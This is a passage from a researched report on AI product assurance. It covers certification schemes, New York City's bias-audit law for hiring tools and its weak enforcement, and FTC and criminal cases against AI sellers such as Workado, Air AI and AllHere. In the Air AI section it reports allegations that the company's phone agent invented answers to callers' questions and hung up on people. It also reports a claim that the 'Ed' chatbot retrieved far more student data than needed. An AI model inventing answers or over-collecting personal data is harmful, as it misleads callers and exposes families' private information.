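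These lessons weigh against relying on a common library of attacks and support AIUC-1's requirement to test risks specific to the customer. However, the results of Singapore's tailored tests cannot be compared, so a buyer choosing between two chatbots learns little if each passed a different test. In July 2025 Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers agents. Singapore has also produced a starter kit of tests for common risks, which could give later pairs a shared minimum.

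| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Singapore's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A particular agent and its controls | How an organisation manages AI | A particular application in use |
| Criteria | AIUC's standard | An international standard | Chosen by each pair |
| Who approves assessors | AIUC | National accreditation bodies | No formal accreditation |
| Product tests | At least every three months | Left to the company | During the pilot |
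| Result | Certificate for 12 months | Certificate for three years, with annual audits | Published lessons |

### Who holds certificates, and what they cost

Company announcements name at least seven holders of AIUC-1: ElevenLabs, Fieldguide, Fin, Harvey, Cursor, Lovable and KPMG. The full number is higher, because KPMG's list of holders also includes unnamed "other leading enterprise AI platforms". The named holders sell software or services to businesses, and several have very large customers. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are harder to count because many certifiers issue them. KPMG and Fieldguide hold both certificates.

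AIUC-1 has no list price. Mindgard says that the cost depends on the size of the deployment, the auditor and how many gaps the vendor has to close, and that the scheme is realistically aimed at large businesses. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 also quote a price for each client.

Certification can cost a small vendor far more per customer than a large one. At an invented price of £60,000 a year, including staff time, a company with 10,000 customers would spend £6 on each, while a vendor with 20 clinics would spend £3,000 on each. In the earlier example, a good booking assistant made its vendor at most £3,000 per clinic, so the certificate would use up the entire margin. Desai warns that assurance too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market. A cheaper certificate with a narrower scope might serve the clinic better, provided it covered the calendar and urgent calls.

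### Whether certified products fail less

There appears to be no published evidence that certified AI products fail less often than others. KPMG's announcement gives how many tests its agent went through, but not how many it failed. Insurers' willingness to cover ElevenLabs suggests they find the tests informative, but an insurer can also cover a risky product by charging more.

Comparing the failure rates of certified and uncertified companies could mislead, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. AIUC assesses vendors before and after they repair their controls, so it could produce better evidence by running the same attacks both times and publishing the change. As insurance claims come in, it could also check whether agents with worse test results cause more losses.

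The claims data will take years to accumulate. If 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones caused a claim each year, a study would have to follow roughly 1,140 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The before-and-after comparison would need far fewer agents, because each one goes through hundreds of tests.

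## Audits required by law: New York City's rule on hiring tools

AIUC-1 and SOC 2 are voluntary, and vendors can keep the full reports private. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get an independent bias audit of certain hiring software every year and to publish a summary of the results. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the law made New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

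### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning or a similar statistical technique to make a prediction or classification about a person, and which "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three ways a tool can meet the second condition: the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

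Suppose a clinic in Manhattan gets 200 applications for a receptionist's job, and its software scores each one from 0 to 100. The law applies if the clinic simply interviews the ten highest scorers, but probably not if the manager reads all 200 applications and gives the score no more weight than experience.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that screening counts as an employment decision, so the law can apply even when a person makes the final choice. Software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply is exempt, because those people have not yet applied for a particular job. The law covers jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time, and remote jobs attached to such an office. It also covers employment agencies located in the city.

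### What the employer has to do

Before using the tool, the employer must make sure an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the latest audit and the date it began using the tool. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their results, and how many people the auditor could not place in a group.

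At least 10 business days before using such a tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a reasonable accommodation, for example because of a disability, but the employer does not have to offer a human alternative unless another law requires one. The employer can post a single general notice on the jobs section of its website, where an applicant who goes straight to the application form may never see it.

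These duties fall on the employer, even though most employers lease their tools from a vendor. A vendor may commission an audit for its customers, but the employer is still responsible if there is no audit.

An auditor is not independent if it works for the employer or vendor, has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either, or has helped develop, distribute or use the tool. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, as with SOC 2.

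Penalties go up to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* notes that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advert. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. If a clinic had a 1% chance of paying that, its expected cost would be $5,475, less than the assumed $20,000 price of an audit.

### The impact ratio

The audit's central figure compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

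impact ratio = (selection rate of a group) / (selection rate of the most selected group)

If the tool selects 40 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another, the second group's impact ratio is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two (such as Black women), but not by age or disability.

American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.2 and keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the city's Commission on Human Rights handles claims under the city's own law.

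The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool picks good workers. A program that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group. A program that favoured applicants with a bookshelf behind them might do the same, if bookshelves were equally common in every group.

### How a good ratio can mislead

Many tools give applicants a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for women for interview selection is 5/15, or 0.33.

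Pooling data from several employers can also hide differences. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time, and the employers need not be hiring for similar jobs. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one employer, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for another. Each employer has a ratio of 0.6, but the pooled audit shows no difference, because the tool selected 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women overall.

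Without pooling, though, most small employers would have too few applicants to measure anything. Even the ratio of 0.75 in the example above could be due to chance. If a tool had a 35% chance of selecting each person, two groups of 100 would differ by 10 or more selections about 16% of the time. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap of 10 percentage points would almost never arise by chance. DCWP lets auditors decide how much data is enough. If there is too little, they may use test data, and the city requires only an explanation of where that data came from.

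Many applicants also decline to give their sex or race. Suppose the tool selects 40 of 100 men, 36 of 100 women and 20 of 50 people who did not state their sex. The published ratio is 0.9. If the 20 selected were all men and the 30 rejected were all women, the true ratio would be 0.55. This worst case is very unlikely, but the audit can't show how far the true ratio is from it. DCWP does not let auditors fill the gaps by guessing people's sex or race from other information, such as their names, so the ratio is free of errors from wrong guesses but still leaves these applicants out.

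### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The study does not conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some may use no such tool, or may have decided that their managers give the score too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have sent the notice by email, which is allowed. Still others may have broken the law, for instance because they had never heard of it or had commissioned an audit but not published the results. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from outside, so they can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest do not. The study calls this "null compliance".

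The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier study found 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct reports, and that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been even-handed, or vendors may have fixed them before the audit. An employer with a poor result also had good reasons to stop using the tool, decide that the law did not apply, or risk a fine. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the penalty for not publishing.

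*Null Compliance* covers the law's first months, when some employers were probably still looking for an auditor. Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024, by which time employers had had longer to find one.

### What the published audits contain

Hundreds of hours of searching turned up 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a report among them. By an industry estimate, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap suggests that the law reaches only a small part of the market. It does not measure evasion, because much of that software may fall outside the law and not every large company hires in New York.

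The city has no central collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues found them on careers pages, in privacy policies and on auditors' own sites, in formats ranging from slide presentations to web tables. Some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which erased the only public record of whether the tool had improved. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they had to drop it from their data.

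The audits had the weaknesses described above, including missing demographic data, unclear pooling, doubtful use of test data, and measures that did not match how employers used the tools. The researchers showed that many of the tools could be breaking the four-fifths rule after accounting for the missing data. The audits do not rule this out, but the finding does not show that the tools discriminate.

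They also raise the possibility of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data that produces the most favorable ratio. The law does not set the period or region the data must come from, though the summary should explain any limits. An employer that calculated the ratio for several periods and published the best one would benefit in the same way as a company that tests 27 versions of a chatbot and reports one score.

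Some of the remedies the researchers recommend are inexpensive: a public repository, a standard format that computers can read, and a rule that old audits stay available. These would let an applicant or a small employer compare tools in minutes, and let a researcher see when a ratio jumped for no stated reason.

Despite these faults, the law has made more information public than most assurance schemes do. A clinic can read one of these audits without signing a confidentiality agreement, and the researchers could find the flaws because the audits are public.

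### The state auditors' check

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller judged the city's system "ineffective".

DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors later reviewed the same set and found at least 17. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI, advises employers on such audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

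The 17 are potential violations that nobody has proved. They also don't show how common violations are among employers in general, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that had ignored the law completely would not have been on those lists. The comparison is still damaging to the city, since both sets of reviewers had the same documents. DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office, but DLA Piper says the department used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

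### Why almost nobody complained

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. State auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general information line, and trying to report problems with hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation.

DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline (2026). The faulty telephone line probably explains only a small part of this. Even if three quarters of complaints were lost, the two received would imply about eight attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers. The larger reason is likely that someone who gets a rejection email doesn't know whether software scored them, how much weight the employer gave the score, or whether the law required an audit.

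Some months earlier, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, had told the City Council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said it had received few complaints.

In its reply to the state auditors, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is true but means little because the agency had hardly looked for any. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better reviews of bias audits, and demonstrations of the tools. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations that don't depend on complaints, or to investigate fully the violations the state auditors had flagged. The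 last refusal is the hardest to defend, because the auditors had already identified the cases.

*Null Compliance* reads the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that the law allows such investigations and that the city rarely conducted them. DCWP can at least read what employers publish, as it did in its review of the 32 companies. Finding an employer that publishes nothing is harder because the agency would need to learn how managers use a score inside the company.

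### Enforcement in 2026

The agency changed substantially in 2026 under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and a new research division with 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. Mayuga had said the agency lacked these skills.

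On 1 October, DCWP and two other city agencies declared in a joint policy statement on AI that an organisation can't avoid responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). Later that month, DCWP proposed a rule applying the same principle to the consumer-protection laws.

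The agency has also shown that it will pursue large companies. In September it announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws that DCWP enforces on automated decisions but names no case under it, and it is unclear whether the city has brought one since the state's audit. Employers would learn much more from the first such case than from the policy statement, particularly if it concerned an employer that had decided for itself that the law did not apply.

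New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. If the study gets access to employers' records, it could show how many employers use the tools, which outside researchers could not determine.

### Other American states

Few lawmakers have copied the compulsory audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two states that took different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. Employers must tell employees when they use AI, but the state has postponed the detailed rules on how to do so. Connecticut's law, which borrows some of its framework from New York's, takes effect in October 2027. It requires written notice but not an audit.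 An employer that tests its tool for bias anyway can offer the results as evidence if someone sues.

Illinois therefore prohibits discrimination by hiring tools without requiring anyone to measure it, while New York City requires a bias audit and leaves the prohibition to other laws. Because a bad result has legal consequences in Illinois, an employer there has reason both to test its tools thoroughly and to keep any such result quiet.

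Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that covers AI used in hiring, lending, housing and other important decisions. As passed, it required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Employers would have had to assess each system every year, explain a rejection to the applicant and offer an appeal, with some exemptions for small firms. They could have done the assessment themselves. Legislators delayed the start from February to June 2026, and Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) lists Colorado among the states with further developments during the year, so an employer there should check the current text.

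### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The rules for this software are separate from the EU's duties on frontier developers and give most of the work to the company that makes the tool. That company must manage risks, examine its training data for bias, keep technical records, design the tool so people can oversee it, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.

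Before selling the tool, the maker must carry out a "conformity assessment", a check that the product meets these requirements. The maker of a hiring tool does this itself, which makes it a first-party check in ISO/IEC's terms. It reviews its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The Act reserves outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, though their makers may also assess themselves if they have fully applied recognised standards.

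The maker also has some discretion over whether the rules apply. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files by format, can fall outside the high-risk class. But the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and software that scores applicants normally does. This closes much of the gap in New York's rule, because coverage no longer depends on how much weight each manager gives the score.

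These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools.

| | Outside audit | Rule on discrimination | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Every year, with a published summary | None in this law; other laws apply | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois | Not required | Prohibits AI with a discriminatory effect | January 2026 |
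| Connecticut | Not required | Using a tool is no defence to a claim | October 2027 |
| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Not required | Reasonable care to prevent it | Delayed to June 2026, with later developments |
| European Union | Not required for hiring tools | Maker must check its data for bias | December 2027 |

The European assessment covers far more than New York's audit, but the tool's maker carries it out and has an interest in the result. New York requires an outside auditor, who has to calculate only one kind of figure. Combining the two would be better than either alone, and a small employer can partly do this through its contract with the vendor. Under the AI Act, a hiring tool's instructions must state how accurate it is and how the maker measured this. Once those rules apply, a clinic in Manhattan could ask a vendor that also sells in Europe for the same document and read it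 alongside the city's bias audit.

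## Products exposed after the sale: three US cases

New York City makes employers get an audit before they use a hiring tool, but most AI products sold in the United States need no outside check. If a product doesn't do what its seller promised, a public authority may step in after customers have paid. The main one is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2025 it brought cases against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, and Air AI, which sold telephone agents to small firms. A third seller, AllHere, built a chatbot for Los Angeles schools and collapsed in 2024. Federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors, but the charges weren't about the chatbot's quality.

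### Workado's 98% claim

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that highlighted sentences likely to have been written by AI. Anyone could try it free, and from September 2023 unlimited use cost $49 a month. On its website, Workado advertised 98% accuracy and said the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, according to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*.

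The FTC alleged that Workado had not built or trained the model inside the tool. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and posted it publicly on Hugging Face. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy, but the training data contained none. The data also contained no text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4, all of which Workado's advertisements named.

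The students had tested the model on several kinds of text and published the results. Workado's figure of 98.3% was the result for academic writing. On a non-academic mixture of human and AI-written text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado ran no tests of its own. It quoted a score for one component of its product, measured under conditions that differed from its customers', as a vendor does when it advertises its model's leaderboard rank.

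### What the 53% measures

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it put the tool's accuracy at 53%, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That description would be fair if the test had equal numbers of human and AI-written texts. Someone guessing on 1,000 such texts would get between 469 and 531 right about 95% of the time, so even 530 right answers, or 53%, could be luck.

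In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the tool's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it caught. That figure leaves out how the tool treated human writing. If the 74.5% comes from the same test and the test was balanced, then

74.5% = (53.2% + *h*) / 2

where *h* is the share of human texts that the tool correctly passed. This makes *h* 95.8%, while a coin would pass only half.

| Per 100 texts of each kind | AI-written, flagged | AI-written, missed | Human, wrongly flagged | Human, passed |
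|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workado's model | 53 | 47 | 4 | 96 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

On these figures, a flag was right 53 times out of 57, but AI had written a third of the texts that the tool passed, so a customer learned little from a pass about whether a human had written the text. As with the sepsis alerts, flags are right less often when what they detect is rare. In a batch of 1,000 student essays of which AI wrote 100, the tool would flag 53 of those 100 and 38 of the 900 human-written essays.

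The FTC mislabelled a statistic in its announcement of the case, but Workado's claim was still badly wrong, since 74.5% is far below 98.3%.

### What the order requires

Workado settled, and the FTC approved a final order in August 2025. Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025) reports that the company could not be reached for comment when the case became public. The order bars Workado from advertising how well its AI detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. The company must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC on its compliance.

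The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) also lists a duty to describe the evidence for such a claim on Workado's website within a day of making it. This duty would help buyers most, because they could see that a figure came from research abstracts. But it applies only to Workado and lasts 20 years.

The order requires no fine or refunds from Workado, though each later violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088. The advertisements had been gone for ten months when the FTC announced the case. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, nevertheless praised the FTC for using its powers this way and urged it to continue.

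### Evidence before the claim

The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The principle goes back to a 1972 decision about a sunburn treatment sold by Pfizer. The evidence required depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of proof, such as a clinical trial, the company needs at least that. A claim that turns out to be true can still break the rule if the company had no evidence for it at the time.

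The FTC therefore does not have to test the product. It can ask for the company's file and compare it with the advertisement. The booking vendor's 500 practice calls support "98% of practice calls booked correctly" but not "98% of your patients' calls". However, a vendor that promises only "effortless scheduling" has made no measurable claim, and a product can be dangerous even if all its advertising is accurate.

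### Air AI's telephone agents

Air AI sold a product similar to the clinic's booking assistant, a "conversational AI" that would make and take phone calls in place of staff. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that the company and its owners took roughly $19 million from customers, starting in February 2023 or earlier. They charged $15,000 to $30,000 for an "Access Card", which combined business coaching with software. A licence to use the phone agent and resell it to other businesses cost $25,000 to $100,000. The FTC says the price seemed to depend on how much each customer could pay.

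According to the marketing, the agent could hold phone conversations of up to 40 minutes and do a full-time employee's job without training. The FTC alleges that it often could not place a call, schedule an appointment or take down an email address, and that customers had to script an answer to every question a caller might ask. One licence holder spent months building a demonstration for a construction company, then decided he could not show it because the agent read out parts of the script not meant for callers, hung up on people moments after they answered, and invented answers to questions he had not covered.

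The company also promised licence holders large incomes, claiming in one video that a single big client could earn them a million dollars a month. The FTC alleges that most customers never made the promised money. It puts individual losses at up to $100,000 in the opening summary of its complaint, but at up to $250,000 in its announcement.

### A refund guarantee without the money behind it

Air AI promised refunds in its contracts. One version of the Access Card contract promised a full refund if the customer had not earned at least double the price within six months. Under licence contracts, the company would buy the licence back after 120 days for any reason, if the customer had met conditions such as placing a set number of calls. The FTC alleges that the company rarely paid. In one case, a customer tried to cancel within 72 hours, as his contract allowed, and the company used the guarantee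 to talk him out of it.

The clearest account from Air AI's side is an email that Ryan O'Donnell, one of the owners, sent to several customers in August 2024. He wrote that attempts to raise money had failed, that the owners had spent all their own cash, and that they were working to pay the outstanding refunds. The FTC alleges that they kept selling licences anyway.

A guarantee can help buyers recognise a good product, but only if the seller pays the refunds. A seller whose $30,000 product fails 10% of customers can expect to refund an average of $3,000 per sale. If the product fails 90% of them, the average rises to $27,000, so a bad seller that pays every refund can't afford to offer the guarantee. But a bad seller that honours only one refund request in 20 expects to pay $1,350 per sale, less than the honest seller pays. A buyer who can't see the seller's accounts can't tell the two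 guarantees apart.

The FTC announced a settlement of the case on 24 March 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). The FTC set the judgment at $18 million but suspended nearly all of it because the defendants could not pay. They were to pay $50,000 for customers. If the FTC divided that in proportion to each customer's share of the $19 million, someone who had paid $30,000 would get back about $79.

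The proposed order would ban Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without evidence. They could still sell AI software if they described it honestly. The order takes effect once a judge signs it. Because the parties settled, the allegations never went to trial.

The FTC could ask for money in this case because it accused Air AI of breaking specific rules on telemarketing and business opportunities. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's usual way of recovering customers' money in court when a company has broken only the general ban on deception. The business opportunity rule also requires sellers to provide a disclosure document at least seven days before the customer signs or pays, and the FTC alleges that Air AI failed to provide the required documents.

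### How many cases, and what changed under a new chairman

Between September 2024 and August 2025, the FTC brought at least 11 cases against sellers of AI products or of business schemes marketed as AI. It announced five of them together in September 2024 as "Operation AI Comply". The exact total depends on whether to count schemes that advertised AI but barely used it. In some cases, buyers did better than Workado's customers. For example, a settlement with Evolv, which sold AI weapons scanners, let some schools cancel their contracts.

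One of the five cases from September 2024, against Rytr, no longer stands. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. The FTC alleged that it produced detailed reviews with no basis in what the user had typed, and a final order in December 2024 banned Rytr from selling such a service. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman the next month. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review past orders and drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025, saying the original complaint had not met the law's requirements.

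The Rytr case was about what customers might do with a tool that worked as described, while Workado and Air AI allegedly misdescribed their own products. The FTC brought the Workado and Air AI cases under Ferguson, by unanimous votes, and settled with Air AI three months after it dropped the Rytr order. So the agency has retreated from policing misuse, but a buyer misled about a product has about as much protection as before. A December 2025 executive order directed the FTC to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. That instruction is about the states' powers and does not remove a seller's duty to have evidence for its claims.

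### AllHere and the Los Angeles chatbot

In mid-2023, the Los Angeles school board approved a $6.2 million contract with AllHere, a small Boston company, according to *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026). The company was to build "Ed", a chatbot to advise students and their families.

AllHere beat two other bidders. The district's rules call for a panel to score bids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho's big bet on AI imploded at L.A. schools* (2026). But the company had little experience of AI and was best known for automated text messages, such as those sent when a student missed school. The district described its bidding as "rigorous and competitive" and said no off-the-shelf product met its needs, according to LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*. A senior official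 later defended the choice by citing favourable press coverage of AllHere and its founder, which is a poor substitute for looking at a company's accounts.

It is unclear what else the district checked. In September 2024, the education news site The 74 asked for the bids and the district's evaluation of them. Seventeen months later, an official wrote back to ask whether the site still wanted the documents.

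Alberto Carvalho, then the superintendent, launched the chatbot Ed in March 2024 and said it would be available immediately to 55,000 students in 101 schools. Only a small number of schools tried it, each with a sample of students and parents. By June AllHere had laid off most of its staff, and the district switched Ed off. The district had paid about $3 million, and officials say it received the services it paid for, a claim Keierleber and Moore found hard to substantiate. Carvalho called Ed "a product that works", but so few people used it that there is little evidence of whether it did.

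Chris Whiteley, a former AllHere engineering director, raised a separate concern about privacy. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Carvalho, who unplugged school AI chatbot, wants task force*, 2024) that Ed retrieved all the personal information the district held on a student and the student's family whenever the student sent a message, even just "Hello". He also alleged that AllHere processed data on overseas servers, which its contract did not allow. He knew of no actual data breach, and Carvalho said the company had denied the allegations. A buyer would have to inspect what the software sent to the model to notice such a fault, because Ed's answers could look normal.

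### What prosecutors have charged

In November 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft against AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin (*CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). Prosecutors allege that she defrauded investors of nearly $10 million. They say she claimed revenue of $3.7 million when the true figure was $11,000 (Keierleber, *Feds Charge Once-Lauded AllHere AI Founder in $10M Scheme to Defraud Investors*, 2024), and 92 clients when AllHere never had more than 31 (Law360, *AI School Tech Founder Stole $10M From Investors, DOJ Says*).

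Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty. Keierleber and Moore checked the court file in March 2026 and found no activity since September 2025, when the court had allowed more time for talks about resolving the case. A verdict would not show whether Ed was a good chatbot.

It is also unclear whether Los Angeles saw the client figures that investors saw. If it did, phoning a few of the listed clients would have been a powerful check. If 31 of 92 listed clients are real, the chance that five picked at random are all real is about 0.3%. The buyer has to pick them, because a vendor asked for five references will supply real ones.

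In February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, and the home of a sales consultant who had represented AllHere and had known Carvalho for years. The consultant claims AllHere owes her $630,000, about a tenth of the contract's value. Carvalho denies wrongdoing. Neither he nor the consultant had been charged as of March (Los Angeles Times, *LAUSD Supt. Carvalho breaks silence on FBI raid of his home, office*, 2026). Education Week (2026) reported in June that Carvalho, who had left the job by then, still faced no charges.

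The public has learned very little from the district's own inquiries. An outside law firm found no red flags in the choice of AllHere, but its confidential review did not cover any ties between Carvalho and the company's promoters. Carvalho promised in July 2024 that a task force would report in about three months, but 19 months later it had published nothing.

Other criminal cases against AI sellers have also centred on investors. In April 2026 prosecutors charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI training software, with using sham customers to invent at least 90% of its 2023 revenue. The law firm Debevoise points out in *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) that the alleged conduct was conventional accounting fraud and did not concern AI. Prosecutors do sometimes bring charges over lies about the technology,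 as in 2025, when they accused the founder of the shopping app Nate of telling investors that AI completed purchases that human workers made. But it is much easier to prove that a revenue figure is false than that a chatbot works poorly, so a school or clinic cannot count on a criminal case to establish whether a product works.

### For and against acting after the harm

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared penalties imposed after harm with safety rules that apply beforehand. Penalties work well when sellers know more about their products than a regulator does, and they are cheap to run because authorities deal only with cases where harm occurs. They work badly when a seller can't pay for the harm it causes or is likely to escape a lawsuit.

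Workado's case supports acting after the sale. The company could have read the students' results in minutes, so it didn't need a regulator to learn that the 98% figure was wrong for marketing copy. Licensing text detectors would have imposed costs on every honest seller, and the licensing tests might have been out of date by the next generation of models.

The Air AI case is the strongest argument on the other side. About 30 months passed between the first alleged sales and the FTC's complaint, and by then there was almost nothing left to recover. A bigger judgment would not have helped, because a seller that has run out of money has no more to lose. The other weakness is that faults can stay hidden. If no patient traces a delayed diagnosis back to the booking assistant, nobody complains and the FTC has nothing to investigate.

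Acting afterwards is therefore reasonable for specific claims by sellers with assets, but it is too weak where customers pay large sums in advance or a hidden fault can injure someone. Some remedies would cost far less than licensing. Lawmakers could require every company that advertises an accuracy figure to publish its evidence, as Workado now must. Honest sellers already have to hold that evidence. Lawmakers could also require sellers that offer a refund guarantee to keep customers' payments in a separate account until the guarantee expires. Neither measure would have saved Ed, because the school district's supplier ran out of money.

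### What a buyer can do before signing

Buyers can get some of this protection by contract. Experts who spoke to Education Week (2024) about Ed blamed a vaguely defined problem, an inexperienced vendor and a rushed timetable. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement*, a short guide for American state governments, recommends that buyers run a paid trial before full use and ask for results from real work, not a controlled demonstration. This advice comes from people who work on public purchasing, not from experiments, but it fits all three cases.

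A trial is worth its price if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the product is bad, *d* the chance that the trial reveals it, *L* the loss the buyer would avoid and *c* the cost. For a $30,000 purchase, a $1,500 trial that exposes a bad product 80% of the time is worthwhile if the chance of a bad product is above 6.25%. The clinic should run the trial on a copy of its own calendar, with enough randomly chosen requests to tell a good result from luck. The agreement should also bar the vendor from keeping or training on the clinic's data.

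The clinic should write down what counts as success before the trial starts. The Open Contracting Partnership prefers a goal such as "reduce documentation time by 40%" to a list of features. For the booking assistant, success might mean that at least 90% of requests end in the right appointment, every caller who mentions an urgent symptom reaches a person, and receptionists spend a quarter less time on the phone. Clinic staff should measure the results. Nobody could have disproved Carvalho's claim that Ed would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before" after a few months.

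The guide also recommends a clause that lets the buyer leave with 60 to 90 days' notice. A small clinic may not be able to negotiate one, but Open Contracting Partnership's *Hacks for better AI procurement* suggests shorter contracts with smaller budgets, and many vendors offer a monthly plan. The payment schedule matters as much as the notice period. If the assistant costs £10,000 a year and the clinic pays monthly, 60 days' notice costs about £1,700. If the clinic pays for three years in advance, it could lose £30,000 and have only a promise of a refund, like Air AI's customers. Los Angeles had paid about half of its contract when AllHere failed, and could stop paying the rest.

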